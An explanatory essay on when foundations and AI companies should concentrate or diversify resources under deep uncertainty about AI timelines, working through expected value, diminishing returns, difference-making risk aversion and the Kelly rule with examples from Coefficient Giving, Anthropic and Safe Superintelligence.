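# When an organisation should concentrate or diversify under deep uncertainty about AI

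## The decision and a worked example

An organisation whose work depends on artificial intelligence has to plan around an AI trajectory, a course that AI development could take, including how fast it goes, which companies and countries lead it, and how it affects the rest of the world. A plan that suits one trajectory may achieve little on another. The organisation can *concentrate*, putting all or most of its resources behind one plan, or *diversify*, splitting them over several plans whose success depends on different things. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have proposed rules for making such decisions, but most of the rules require probabilities, and informed people disagree about the probabilities for AI. Much of the disagreement concerns timelines, the estimates of how long it will be before AI transforms the world.

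### Where the choice comes up

Foundations face this decision when they divide their grants. If AI transforms the world within a few years, the useful grants will mostly be those that produce results by then. If it takes fifteen years, a foundation may do more good by helping to start a research field or by training students. The philosopher Toby Ord lists both as slow projects in *Broad Timelines*, a Forethought essay on how to plan when nobody knows when AI will transform the world.

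Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large funder of AI safety work and plans for both cases. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes one team that works out what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years, while its other AI teams "hedge across different possible timelines". The foundation committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant so far, which it describes as betting big, is $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution. That is less than a sixth of the total expected for 2026, which leaves most of the money for other grants.

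AI laboratories choose between concentrating and diversifying when they pick research lines. In a conversation that Versolexis transcribed, Demis Hassabis, as head of Google DeepMind, told Hannah Fry that about half of the laboratory's effort went into scaling (building larger versions of systems that already work) and half into innovation. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that he has since left that post. Hassabis's reason for the even split was a bet that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, would need both. If that is right, the two halves are parts of a single plan, and neither is worth much without the other. The split would be a hedge if either line might be enough by itself.

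Safe Superintelligence, the company Ilya Sutskever started after leaving OpenAI, is much more concentrated. Fortune (2025) quoted its website as promising "one goal and one product". The company could still try many research ideas, since an organisation can concentrate on one aim while diversifying the means.

For a company that sells AI, the largest decision of this kind may be how much computing power to order. Data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so the company must order before it knows what its customers will want. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worked through the problem in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Anthropic's revenue was then about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold each year. At that pace, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If Anthropic ordered $1 trillion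 a year of computing power to match, and revenue then reached only $800 billion or the growth came a year late, the company would go bankrupt. Ordering too little is also risky, because customers who cannot get enough capacity may go to a competitor.

By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing. It expected to incur $451.6 billion of that before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The company must pay for much of its cloud computing even if it doesn't use it. But many of its customers can cut their usage or leave at short notice, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026).

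### Expected value, risk and deep uncertainty

The *expected value* of an option is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. In an example from his essay, Ord thinks a book takes about five years from planning to having much effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. If a book that arrives in time is worth 10 units and one that arrives too late is worth nothing, the book's expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 units. The risk of being too late reduces the book's value by only a fifth.

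An article certain to be worth 8 units would have the same expected value as the book. The two differ in *risk*, which in the technical sense means uncertainty about the outcome when the probabilities are known. In roulette, the standard example, a player who bets on red at a European table does not know where the ball will land but knows that 18 of the 37 pockets are red.

*Ambiguity* is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. The same player faces ambiguity at a wheel that the casino may have tampered with. Red still has some probability, but the player can no longer work it out by counting pockets.

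Under *deep uncertainty*, informed people cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model for estimating them. AI forecasting is much like this. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that people disagree about when AGI will arrive partly because they define it differently, but that much of the disagreement remains when they share definitions and information. People with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. A foundation or company therefore cannot expect to settle the question by hiring a better forecaster.

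*Diversification* protects an organisation to the extent that its options depend on different things. A farmer who plants one crop that grows well in wet summers and another that grows well in dry ones will have something to sell either way. Bets are *correlated* when they tend to succeed or fail together because they rest on the same assumption or resource. For example, Anthropic buys computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and several others. If one supplier fails to deliver, it can still use the others, but if demand for AI falls, it has too much capacity from all of them at once. The number of separate contracts, grants or research teams is therefore a poor measure of diversification unless one also knows what would make them fail.

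### How many, how much and when

People who urge caution about AI plans can mean quite different things by it. They may want the organisation to back more plans, or to stake less money, or to wait. These are answers to separate questions:

1. How many options should the organisation back?
2. How much of its resources should it put at risk at all?
3. When should it commit?

A foundation could put a tenth of its endowment into a single plan and keep the rest in reserve, which would be a concentrated but modest commitment. If it instead spent its whole endowment this year on twenty plans, it would be diversified but have nothing left for next year. Advice to "spread your bets" addresses only how many plans to fund, so an organisation that follows it may still commit too much money, or commit it too soon.

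Anthropic's orders for computing power illustrate the second question. Nearly everything the company does depends on people paying for AI, but it can vary how much it stakes on that. In December 2025 Amodei said that Anthropic wanted to buy only as much computing power as it could pay for even in a "10th percentile" scenario, as The Decoder reported. This means a scenario so poor that the company sees only about a one-in-ten chance of doing worse. Taken literally, the policy leaves up to a one-in-ten chance that Anthropic can't pay its bills, though Amodei expected the company to be fine "in almost all worlds". The policy also depends entirely on Anthropic's own estimate of a bad outcome, which under deep uncertainty is as open to dispute as any other estimate. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in October 2026 that it had to expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments.

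The third question involves a cost, part of which is visible in Anthropic's results. The company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, it attributed the loss mainly to $2.0 billion of charges for a donation-matching programme and $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. The $5.0 billion is the full bill for that capacity, not just the premium, so it overstates the cost of committing late. Committing early avoids the higher unit price of late commitment, but the company may end up paying for capacity it never uses.

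Waiting has a different downside for foundations. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and expand, so money they receive today is worth more to them than the same money in two years. A funder that waits two years will know more about which trajectory the world is on, but how much more is disputed. Ord doubts that the uncertainty about timelines will clear up before the events arrive. If he is right, a funder that waits for clarity delays the growth of the organisations it supports and learns little in return.

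### A foundation with two programmes

The rules for choosing are easier to compare in a simple example. A foundation has $100 million and two programmes to spend it on.

With all of the foundation's money, Programme A yields 100 units of benefit if AI transforms the world by the end of 2030 ("early") and nothing otherwise. Programme B, which is slower, yields 60 units with the same funding if the transformation comes after 2030 ("late") and nothing otherwise. The example assumes that the transformation eventually happens, so if the probability of early is *p*, the probability of late is 1 − *p*.

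A unit can be whatever the foundation cares about, as long as it means the same thing in both worlds. This is a stronger assumption than it looks, because the foundation has to be able to say how much a good result in 2029 is worth relative to one in 2045. The numbers 100 and 60 are invented. One reason to make the early payoff larger is Ord's observation that work on AI safety and governance is probably more neglected now than it will be later, so a contribution now counts for more. Ord also stresses how much a new field or organisation can grow given time, and a foundation that gave this more weight could reasonably swap the two numbers.

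The payoffs are proportional to funding. Let *x* be the share of the money that goes to Programme A; the remaining 1 − *x* goes to Programme B. The foundation receives 100*x* units if the transformation is early and 60(1 − *x*) if it is late.

| Share to A (*x*) | Money to A | Money to B | Payoff if early | Payoff if late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $100 million | 0 | 60 |
| 0.25 | $25 million | $75 million | 25 | 45 |
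| 0.5 | $50 million | $50 million | 50 | 30 |
| 0.75 | $75 million | $25 million | 75 | 15 |
| 1 | $100 million | $0 | 100 | 0 |
| any *x* | *x* × $100 million | (1 − *x*) × $100 million | 100*x* | 60(1 − *x*) |

Every $10 million that the foundation moves from B to A adds 10 units in the early world and subtracts 6 in the late one, so no split is best in both. Exactly one programme succeeds in each world, which makes their outcomes perfectly negatively correlated and means that splitting the money guarantees some payoff. Real programmes seldom offer that guarantee, because both may fail, for instance if they rely on the same government to act.

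The remaining input is the probability of the early scenario. Credible estimates in the example run from 0.2 to 0.6, with 0.4 as the working figure. This range is loosely in line with published views, such as Ord's 1 in 5 for the next five years and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median of 2030, though the two define the event differently and Amodei's forecasts imply a probability above 0.6. Sensible people on the foundation's staff would give estimates at both ends of the range, and no experiment the foundation can run before committing the money will show which of them is right.

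The foundation could take the middle figure and proceed as if 0.4 were printed on the wheel. Some of the rules discussed below permit this. Under others, the foundation should also consider the width of the range. Each rule must give a value of *x* for this foundation, and since the payoffs are the same every time, any difference between the values will come from the rule and how it handles the range.

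The example simplifies a real foundation's position in three ways that affect the answer. First, it assumes no diminishing returns, so the last million dollars in a programme achieves as much as the first. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, already reports that staff time limits its work more than money does. Second, the foundation decides once and cannot revise its decision in light of what it learns before 2030. Third, the example assumes that nobody else funds either programme. Ord suspects that the people already working on the AI transition lean heavily towards early arrival, perhaps so heavily that they are betting on it. A foundation that joined them would want to know how much of Programme A others had already funded.

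## Back the option with the highest expected value

The simplest rule for the foundation is to calculate the expected value of every way of dividing the money and choose the one with the highest. A funder who follows this rule is *risk-neutral*, meaning they consider two options with the same expected value equally good, however widely the outcomes are spread. This rule gives the strongest case for concentration. As long as payoffs are proportional to funding, splitting the money can at best match putting it all into one programme.

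### Why a split cannot win

If the foundation gives a share *x* to Programme A, and the probability of an early transformation is *p*, its expected payoff is

100*px* + 60(1 − *p*)(1 − *x*).

At the working figure of *p* = 0.4 this simplifies to 36 + 4*x*. The expected payoff rises steadily from 36 units with everything in B to 40 with everything in A, and an even split gives 38. Even with twenty programmes, no split can beat putting everything in the best one, because the expected payoff of any split is a weighted average of what each programme would be expected to yield with all the money, and an average can't exceed its largest value.

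Programme A has the higher expected value when 100*p* is greater than 60(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above 0.375. At 0.375, both programmes have an expected value of 37.5 units, so the foundation can divide the money however it likes. If its forecasters lowered their estimate of *p* from 0.4 to 0.35, the foundation would move the whole $100 million from A to B.

A small change in the probability can switch the choice between A and B, but a mistake near the switching point loses little. At 0.35, A is worth 35 units and B 39, so a foundation that wrongly stays with A gives up 4 units in expectation. Mistakes lose much more at the ends of the credible range. At 0.2, A is worth 20 units and B 48, while at 0.6, A is worth 60 and B 24. The rule is therefore only as good as the probability estimate, and the size of the errors in AI forecasts is a separate question.

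The width of the credible range does not affect the choice. Suppose half the staff believe 0.2, the other half believe 0.6, and the director trusts both camps equally. Programme A is worth 20 units on the first view and 60 on the second, for an average of 40. Programme B is worth 48 and 24, for an average of 36. Both averages match the values at 0.4. Ambiguity stops mattering once the director has decided how much weight each camp deserves, though a critic of the rule may well ask where those weights came from.

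A foundation should be risk-neutral because the reason most people are cautious with their own savings doesn't apply to charity. Tomasik (2013), an essay on risk and charitable giving, attributes this caution to money becoming less valuable to its owner as they have more of it, since the first dollars cover basic needs and the last ones might go towards a second mansion. But sparing ten animals from suffering is ten times as good as sparing one, even if the donor doesn't feel ten times as pleased. A donor who splits a gift to be sure of having some effect therefore lowers the expected amount of good, unless the charities are exactly tied.

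### Diminishing returns and thresholds

The all-or-nothing result assumes that returns don't diminish, but in practice they usually do. A charity tends to hire its best candidates and fund its most important projects first. Tomasik mentions Vegan Outreach, which hands out leaflets at schools and is left with less promising schools to visit as it grows. When returns diminish, even a risk-neutral foundation can have good reason to spread its money.

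Suppose that each programme's payoff rises with the square root of the share funded. Full funding still buys 100 units from Programme A in the early world, but half the money now buys 71 units and a quarter buys 50. At *p* = 0.4 the expected payoff becomes

40√*x* + 36√(1 − *x*).

The foundation should keep shifting money to A as long as the next dollar does more expected good there than in B. The marginal returns are equal when *x*/(1 − *x*) = (40/36)², or *x* ≈ 0.55. With roughly $55 million in A and $45 million in B, the expected payoff is 53.8 units, against 40 for A alone. An even split yields 53.7, so small departures from the best split make little difference.

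Changes in the forecast also have a smaller effect. When the estimate drops from 0.4 to 0.35, A's share falls from 55% to 45%, whereas with proportional payoffs it would fall from 100% to zero. A's best share is 15% at an estimate of 0.2 and 86% at 0.6, the two ends of the credible range.

A square root is a convenient curve, but it builds in a lot of spreading because it makes the first dollars in a programme so productive that any programme with some chance of success receives something. Real returns may diminish more slowly. With proportional payoffs and *p* = 0.4, each $10 million adds 4 expected units in A and 3.6 in B, so A's productivity only has to drop by a tenth before the next grant should go to B. At *p* = 0.6 the figures are 6 and 2.4, and A's productivity would have to drop by 60%. A foundation with a clear favourite can therefore be right to concentrate even when returns diminish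 quite steeply, but how steeply they diminish in practice has to be measured.

Returns can also *increase* at low levels of funding. A laboratory may need a certain amount of equipment before it can run any experiment, and a campaign may need staff in several capitals before anybody listens to it. Suppose each programme needs $80 million to work at all, and above that produces benefits in proportion to its funding, as before. The foundation can afford only one programme, and if it gives $50 million to each, it gets nothing in either world.

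The three cases look like this at *p* = 0.4, in expected units:

| Share to A | Proportional payoffs | Square-root payoffs | $80 million threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 0.25 | 37 | 51.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 53.7 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 39 | 52.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The even split is close to the best choice in one column and tied for the worst in another, although the foundation, its attitude to risk and its forecast are the same in both. Someone who recommends spreading the money "to be safe" is therefore assuming something about how much a half-funded programme can achieve.

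### Small donors and large ones

Unlike most donors, the foundation in the example is big enough to push its own programmes into diminishing returns. Suppose other funders have already put $50 million into each programme, payoffs follow the square-root curve, and a new donor has $100,000 to give. At *p* = 0.4, the gift adds about 0.0283 expected units if it goes to A and 0.0255 if it goes to B. A gift this small barely changes the return on further funding, so payoffs are nearly proportional to the amount given and the whole sum should go to A. B becomes equally attractive only after A has received another $11.7 million, so only a donor with more than that has a reason to fund both.

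Tomasik reaches the same conclusion about real charities. Vegan Outreach had a budget of about $1 million, and a few hundred thousand dollars more would probably have achieved nearly as much per dollar as usual. A billionaire would have to find many more charities to fund. Tomasik had spent years finding a few with budgets of around $1 million that seemed exceptional, and doubted that a lifetime was enough to find hundreds. A large foundation has to delegate the search to staff who will choose somewhat differently, while applicants learn to describe their projects in terms the foundation likes. Tomasik guessed that $1 billion is worth at most about 300 to 500 times as much as $1 million. If so, the average dollar of the larger sum achieves at most half as much as the average dollar of the smaller one. This is one person's estimate for one set of values, but the reasons behind it apply to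 any very large funder, including Coefficient Giving.

A large donor can also learn more by spreading their donations. Someone who funds several young charities can see which do well and give those more next time. This is more useful to a donor who still has a lot to give, and it doesn't help someone making a single gift.

Very young organisations are an exception to the advice for small donors. Seed money may determine whether a start-up charity can launch, but after that, further money may achieve much less because the charity can only grow so fast. A few hundred thousand dollars can be enough to reach that point, so even a modest donor may do best to give one start-up enough to launch and then fund another.

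### Hits-based giving

A risk-neutral funder should be willing to fail most of the time. *Hits-based giving* is the practice of funding projects that will probably achieve little, because the rare success would be large enough to make up for all the failures. Venture capitalists invest this way, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) adopted the phrase for its grantmaking in 2016.

Suppose a funder can make twenty grants of equal size. Each grant can go to a dependable project that yields 10 units for certain, or to a long shot that has a 5% chance of yielding 400 and otherwise yields nothing. The long shot has an expected value of 20 units, twice that of the dependable project. Twenty dependable grants would therefore produce 200 units, and twenty long shots would produce 400 on average. But if the long shots succeed or fail independently, there is a 36% chance that all twenty fail.

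A portfolio of twenty long shots is diversified in the sense that it backs many options, but the funder didn't choose twenty to be safe. Funders who give this way make many grants mainly because good long shots are small and soon run out of uses for money. If one project could absorb all the money at the same rate of return, putting everything there would be just as good in expectation.

The weak point is the 5% estimate. If the true chance is 2%, the long shot has an expected value of 8 units, and the dependable project is the better choice. Twenty failures in a row would do little to show which figure is right, because that result is fairly likely under either. A funder who backs long shots has to rely on judgement for a long time before the results can confirm or correct it, and a bad funder could also explain its failures by saying that most of its grants were expected to fail.

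### Whose risk is it?

Many donors would find a 36% chance of achieving nothing hard to accept. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) ask what such donors are averse to. Their example is Mustafa, who has $1,000 to give to either a charity that distributes bednets against malaria or one that treats children for parasitic worms. He thinks the bednets are slightly better in expectation, but that each charity has a 50% chance of doing no net good in the long run. Splitting the donation might reduce the chance that none of his money does any good to 25%.

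The split makes Mustafa's own contribution less risky, but it barely changes the risk of the world going badly, which depends on billions of other people and on events that $1,000 can't affect. Diversifying a pension protects the pensioner's whole livelihood, whereas Mustafa's $1,000 is a tiny part of what any beneficiary of either charity has to live on. Greaves and colleagues call his preference for a safer contribution *difference-making risk aversion* and argue that it conflicts with simply wanting the world to be better.

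The two kinds of risk aversion would lead the foundation to very different choices. Suppose it values each of its own possible payoffs at its square root, so that a payoff four times as large counts only twice as much. With proportional returns and *p* = 0.4, it would put about 43% of its money into Programme A and accept an expected payoff of 37.7 units instead of the 40 it could have had.

Now suppose the foundation applies the same square root to the state of the whole world. Say, again with invented numbers, that without the foundation the world is worth 500 units if the transformation is early and 1,000 if it is late, because people have had longer to prepare. The foundation would then put everything into A if *p* is above about 0.32 and everything into B if *p* is below about 0.29, and would split only between those values. Its caution leads it to concentrate on the programme that helps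 in the worse world. The foundation's contribution would surely be smaller relative to everything else than it is in this example, which would make the range for splitting even narrower.

Greaves and colleagues give two main arguments that difference-making risk aversion is a mistake for anyone who aims to do good. One involves a coin toss. If the donor does nothing, the world will be worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. A "steady" option adds 10 either way, which makes the world worth 20 or 10. A "swapped" option adds nothing on heads and slightly more than 20 on tails, which makes it worth 10 or slightly more than 20. Both options give an even chance of 10, and otherwise the swapped option gives a little more. The swapped option therefore *stochastically dominates* the steady one, meaning that it is at least as likely to reach any given level of goodness, and more likely to reach some. Yet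 a donor who dislikes risk in their own contribution prefers the steady option, because the swapped one leaves an even chance of having made no difference. A donor who values a contribution at its square root would choose the swapped option only if it added more than 40 on tails.

The other argument involves two donors, Rio and Renzo, who each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives for certain but also does a small harm, equivalent to losing *x* lives. The risky project saves either four lives or none, with equal chances. The two risky projects are perfectly anticorrelated, so if both donors choose them, one saves four lives and the other saves none. The totals are:

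| | Rio chooses safe | Rio chooses risky |
|---|---|---|
| Renzo chooses safe | 4 − 2*x* | 2 − *x* or 6 − *x* |
| Renzo chooses risky | 2 − *x* or 6 − *x* | 4 |

Each donor, looking at their own contribution, compares saving 2 − *x* lives for certain with an even chance of saving four or none. If both are averse to this risk and *x* is small, both choose the safe project, and together they save 4 − 2*x*. If both had chosen the risky one, they would have saved four lives with certainty. Greaves and colleagues call this *collective defeat*. The loss can be large. Donors who value their own contribution at its square root will choose the safe project for any *x* below 1. With *x* at 0.9, they save the equivalent of 2.2 lives when they could have saved four for certain.

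Rio and Renzo agree on the probabilities, both know that the other outcome is better, and would make the same choices again after talking it over. Their failure therefore doesn't come from misjudging each other or being unable to communicate, which can also make well-meaning people fail together. Greaves and colleagues prove that people can't fail in this way if they share the same probabilities and maximise expected value on the same scale of goodness. Sharing probabilities is hard under deep uncertainty. In another of the paper's examples, two friends want the same outcomes but disagree about what will produce them. Each does what seems best, and both end up worse off. Two foundations that disagree about timelines could end up worse off in the same way, even if neither is averse to risk.

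The argument also applies to ambiguity. Suppose two donors bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn, one on black and one on red. Each can use an urn with known proportions or one with unknown proportions, where a win saves slightly more lives. If both use the unknown urn, exactly one of them must win, so they are certain to save the larger number. Donors who dislike ambiguity in their own contribution will both use the known urn and save fewer people. Programmes A and B are similar, because exactly one of them will produce a benefit whatever the probability of an early transformation. Two foundations that each backed a different programme would therefore be hedged jointly but not individually.

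This conclusion doesn't rule out all diversification. Greaves and colleagues don't claim that wanting to make a difference is immoral. They suggest that many people who split their donations really want a meaningful life, in which their sacrifice was not for nothing, but they doubt that this motive makes sense for someone who hoped to find meaning in doing good. They also concede that the collective-defeat argument isn't conclusive, because one could accept an account of benevolence that is collectively self-defeating.

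A foundation with nothing to show for ten years' work may lose its donors and its best staff. When calculating an option's expected value, the foundation should estimate how much good that lost support would have done and subtract it from the option's payoff if it fails. If failure would end the organisation, the loss may be so large that it needs a separate rule.

### Can the preference be repaired?

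A published reply, *Better difference-making views*, accepts much of this criticism but tries to save part of the difference-making view. It expresses "substantial sympathy" for caring about the difference one makes, but argues that the standard version goes wrong by comparing every option with one fixed default, usually doing nothing.

That comparison creates a bias towards inaction. Suppose acting and not acting are equally likely to set off a tornado through some long chain of accidents, but in different circumstances. Acting makes the world no riskier. But a donor who is averse to risk in the difference they make gives more weight to the tornado they might cause than to the equally likely one they might prevent, so they prefer to do nothing. If the default is an existing plan, the same bias gives the donor an unjustified attachment to that plan.

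One proposed repair is *statewise sorting*. The donor lists each option's possible outcomes from worst to best, then compares worst with worst and best with best, ignoring which circumstances produce them. In the coin example, doing nothing gives 0 and 10, the steady option gives 10 and 20, and the swapped option gives 10 and a little over 20. The improvements over doing nothing are 10 and 10 for the steady option, and 10 and slightly more than 10 for the swapped one, so the donor now correctly chooses the swapped option. The author admits that this has a drawback, because the difference someone makes is naturally understood as a difference in the circumstances that actually arise, which sorting ignores.

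Sorting does not help Rio and Renzo, however. Whatever Renzo does, Rio's safe project still counts as a certain improvement of 2 − *x*, and the risky one as an even chance of 4 or nothing. Another repair gives less than proportional weight to large losses as well as large gains, which removes the extra aversion to doing harm. This doesn't help them either, because both of their projects improve on doing nothing, and the repaired view is as risk-averse about improvements as the original.

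Further repairs drop the fixed default. A donor might compare each option with a random choice among all of them, or use each option as the default in turn and add up the results. But whether one option beats another can then depend on which other options are available. This violates a principle that decision theorists call the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. The author finds some violations tolerable if there is a good explanation, but offers one for only a few of the proposals.

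It is also doubtful that these views would restore the case for diversifying. The reply compares saving one life for certain with a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million, two options between which a risk-neutral donor is indifferent. Some of the repaired views favour the gamble, because someone who treats it as the default sees a tiny chance that choosing the certain option will mean almost a million fewer lives saved. *Better difference-making views* makes a fair case that one can care about making a difference without the crude bias towards inaction. But diminishing returns give a foundation a better reason to split its money.

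### One company, one product

Safe Superintelligence is about as concentrated as an AI company can be. Ilya Sutskever founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross (Fortune, 2024). The company planned a "straight shot" to superintelligence, without selling lesser systems along the way. It says on its website that it will not be distracted by "management overhead or product cycles".

One argument for backing a single option is that testing a new research idea takes a certain amount of computing power, and a company that spreads its computers over many purposes may have too little left for any one idea. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that Safe Superintelligence, which had then raised $3 billion, was closer to its rivals than it looked. He said that much of their money goes on running models for customers and on product engineers and salespeople, and that their research computing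 is "fragmented" across different lines of work. Patel pointed out that OpenAI reportedly spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than Safe Superintelligence's total funding. Sutskever replied that what counts is how a company uses its computing power. That may be true, but concentrating that power on one idea only helps if the company has chosen the right idea.

Sutskever answered "Maybe" when asked whether the plan was still a straight shot. The plan protects researchers from a commercial race that forces difficult trade-offs on them. But he said that timelines might be long, and that there is a lot of value in people seeing powerful AI out in the world. Long timelines would be a problem for the company, as for the foundation, because a company that earns nothing until it reaches its goal has planned for powerful AI to arrive early. Sutskever had also come to place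 more importance on releasing AI gradually, and added that even a straight shot would involve some gradual release.

The company has since become much richer but has not visibly diversified. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported that it secured a supply of Nvidia's newer computing systems in July 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) reported that the company's computing power was expected to increase tenfold within twelve months, and cited press reports of a $5 billion investment by Nvidia. The company had raised $7 billion before the deal. It still had no revenue and no plans to sell AI products soon.

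A month later that seemed about to change. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported on 26 August that Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, expected its first model by early the following week. Sutskever had said nothing publicly. According to Globes, observers believed some investors were pressing for signs of progress towards a product.

Those investors include Nvidia, Alphabet and the venture firm Sequoia, all of which have other bets on AI. Alphabet owns a direct competitor, Google DeepMind. They can therefore afford to lose their investment in Safe Superintelligence, which is a long shot. The company has no other bet and no revenue, so it can keep trying only as long as its investors are willing to fund it.

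## Limit each bet so that no loss is fatal

An organisation that has lost everything cannot take the next bet. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, set out a rule for sizing bets that gamblers and investors have used ever since. The *Kelly rule* maximises the long-run growth rate of resources, which is equivalent to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. An organisation that follows it never stakes everything on a bet that could lose the whole stake, whereas one that maximises expected value might.

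### Why large stakes stop growth

Suppose an organisation has $1 million and can bet repeatedly, with a 60% chance of doubling its stake and a 40% chance of losing it. Betting everything each time has the highest expected value, but the first loss leaves the organisation with nothing.

If the organisation instead bets a fixed share *f* of whatever it has, each win multiplies its money by 1 + *f* and each loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. In the long run, the share of rounds it wins will be close to *q*, the chance of winning. Its average growth per round, measured in logarithms so that multiplying becomes adding, is then

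*q* ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *f*).

Raising the stake adds growth through the wins at the rate *q*/(1 + *f*) and removes it through the losses at the rate (1 − *q*)/(1 − *f*). Growth is fastest when these rates are equal, at *f* = 2*q* − 1. With a 60% chance of winning, that means staking 20%.

| Share staked each round | Long-run growth per round | $1 million after 60 wins and 40 losses | Average over all possible runs of 100 rounds |
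|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | $4.5 million | $7.2 million |
| 20% | 2.0% | $7.5 million | $50 million |
| 40% | −0.2% | $0.8 million | $2.2 billion |
| 100% | ruin | $0 | $83 trillion |

The enormous averages come from a few very lucky runs. An organisation that stakes everything on every bet has about one chance in 15 billion trillion of winning 100 times in a row, and a single loss leaves it with nothing.

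Staking 40% loses money in the long run because a loss does more damage than an equal percentage gain repairs. A 40% gain followed by a 40% loss leaves 84 cents of each dollar, while a 20% gain and a 20% loss leave 96 cents. For this bet, growth is roughly 0.2*f* − *f*²/2, where *f* is the stake. The first term is the organisation's advantage, which grows in proportion to the stake, and the second is the drag from volatility, which grows with the square of the stake. Halving the Kelly stake therefore halves the advantage but cuts the drag by three quarters, which preserves about three quarters of the growth. At twice the Kelly stake, the drag is as large as the advantage.

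### Staking less when the odds are in dispute

The formula requires a probability, and AI forecasters disagree about probabilities by much more than five percentage points. Even a five-point error can eliminate growth. If the true chance of winning is 55%, an organisation that believes it is 60% and stakes 20% of its money each round won't grow. A 10% stake would give growth of 0.5% a round, the highest rate possible at those odds. If the true chance is 50%, the 20% stake shrinks the organisation's money by 2% a round and the 10% stake by 0.5%.

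This is the case for *fractional Kelly*, which means staking a fixed fraction of what the formula recommends. Halving the stake reduces growth by a quarter if the forecast is right, and preserves some growth if the forecast is moderately too optimistic. It also makes large losses less likely. When bets are small and numerous, someone who stakes the full amount has a one in two chance of falling to half their starting money at some point, compared with one in eight for someone who stakes half as much.

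The right fraction to stake depends partly on how much weight the organisation gives to people who disagree with it. Suppose its own forecasters put the chance of winning an even-money bet at 60%, an equally credible group says 50%, and the director averages them. Kelly's formula applied to 55% gives a stake of 10%, half of what the forecasters' 60% would give. The average already accounts for the disagreement, so the director doesn't need to halve the stake again for the same uncertainty. A director who does so anyway must dislike losses more than the logarithmic utility behind Kelly's formula implies.

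### The foundation puts 40% into Programme A

In the example of a foundation with $100 million, maximising the expected logarithm of the payoff means choosing *x*, Programme A's share, to maximise

*p* ln(100*x*) + (1 − *p*) ln(60(1 − *x*)).

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the 100 and the 60 only add constants. The choice of *x* affects only *p* ln *x* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *x*), which is largest at *x* = *p*. With a 0.4 probability of an early transformation, the foundation puts $40 million into A and $60 million into B. It receives 40 units if the transformation is early and 36 if it is late. The average is 37.6, compared with an average of 40 from backing A alone.

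The answer would still be 40% if A's full payoff were 1,000 units instead of 100, because a logarithm measures proportional changes. Halving the payoff in one world is as bad as halving it in the other, however large either payoff was.

Mistakes in the forecast do limited damage. As the estimate rises across the credible range from 0.2 to 0.6, A's allocation rises only from $20 million to $60 million, whereas the expected-value rule would move the whole $100 million. If the foundation splits its money 40–60 and the true probability is 0.2, the error is equivalent, on the logarithmic scale, to a 9% cut in its payoff in both worlds. If the true probability is 0.6, it is equivalent to an 8% cut.

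It's less clear that the foundation should use a logarithm at all. Kelly's bettor reinvests the winnings, but the foundation makes its decision only once, and its payoff is a benefit to the world, which it can't put back into Programme A.

### Does the rule rest on repetition or on preferences?

*Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, an essay on the Kelly rule, argues that maximising expected value remains consistent when bets repeat, although many people defend the rule by saying that it works only for a single bet. If the bets are independent, the expected value of the final sum is the product of the expected growth in each round, so someone who wants the most money on average should stake everything every time. They will almost certainly go broke, but the plan is still consistent with their goal. Anyone who finds it crazy doesn't value money in proportion to its amount.

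A better defence of the Kelly rule is that, over many rounds, it gives the highest median wealth and does equally well at other fixed percentiles, such as the 10th. The essay tests this with a fair coin that triples the stake on heads and takes it on tails. The Kelly rule would stake a quarter of the player's money on each toss. A player who starts with $100 and stakes half instead will double their money on heads and halve it on tails, so 50 heads in 100 tosses leaves them with $100. But 51 heads would leave them with $400 and 49 with $25, an average of $212.50 across those two results. A player who plans for the typical run ignores this advantage. Maximising the median is also a poor principle because it takes no account of how bad the worst 49% of outcomes are.

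The physicist Ole Peters has a more ambitious defence of the Kelly rule. He argues that an individual lives through events in sequence and so should care about the average over time, not the average over possible worlds. Wealth has no stable average over time, but its growth rate does, and the Kelly rule maximises that rate. The essay objects that Peters has to choose which quantity to average, and that choosing the growth rate is suspiciously close to taking a logarithm without justifying it.

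The economist Paul Samuelson objected to this argument for years, including in a 1979 paper. He accepted that someone who follows Kelly for long enough will very probably end up richer than someone who follows a different rule. But he argued that in the remaining cases the Kelly follower may end up so much poorer that the loss outweighs the likely gain, depending on what the money is worth to them.

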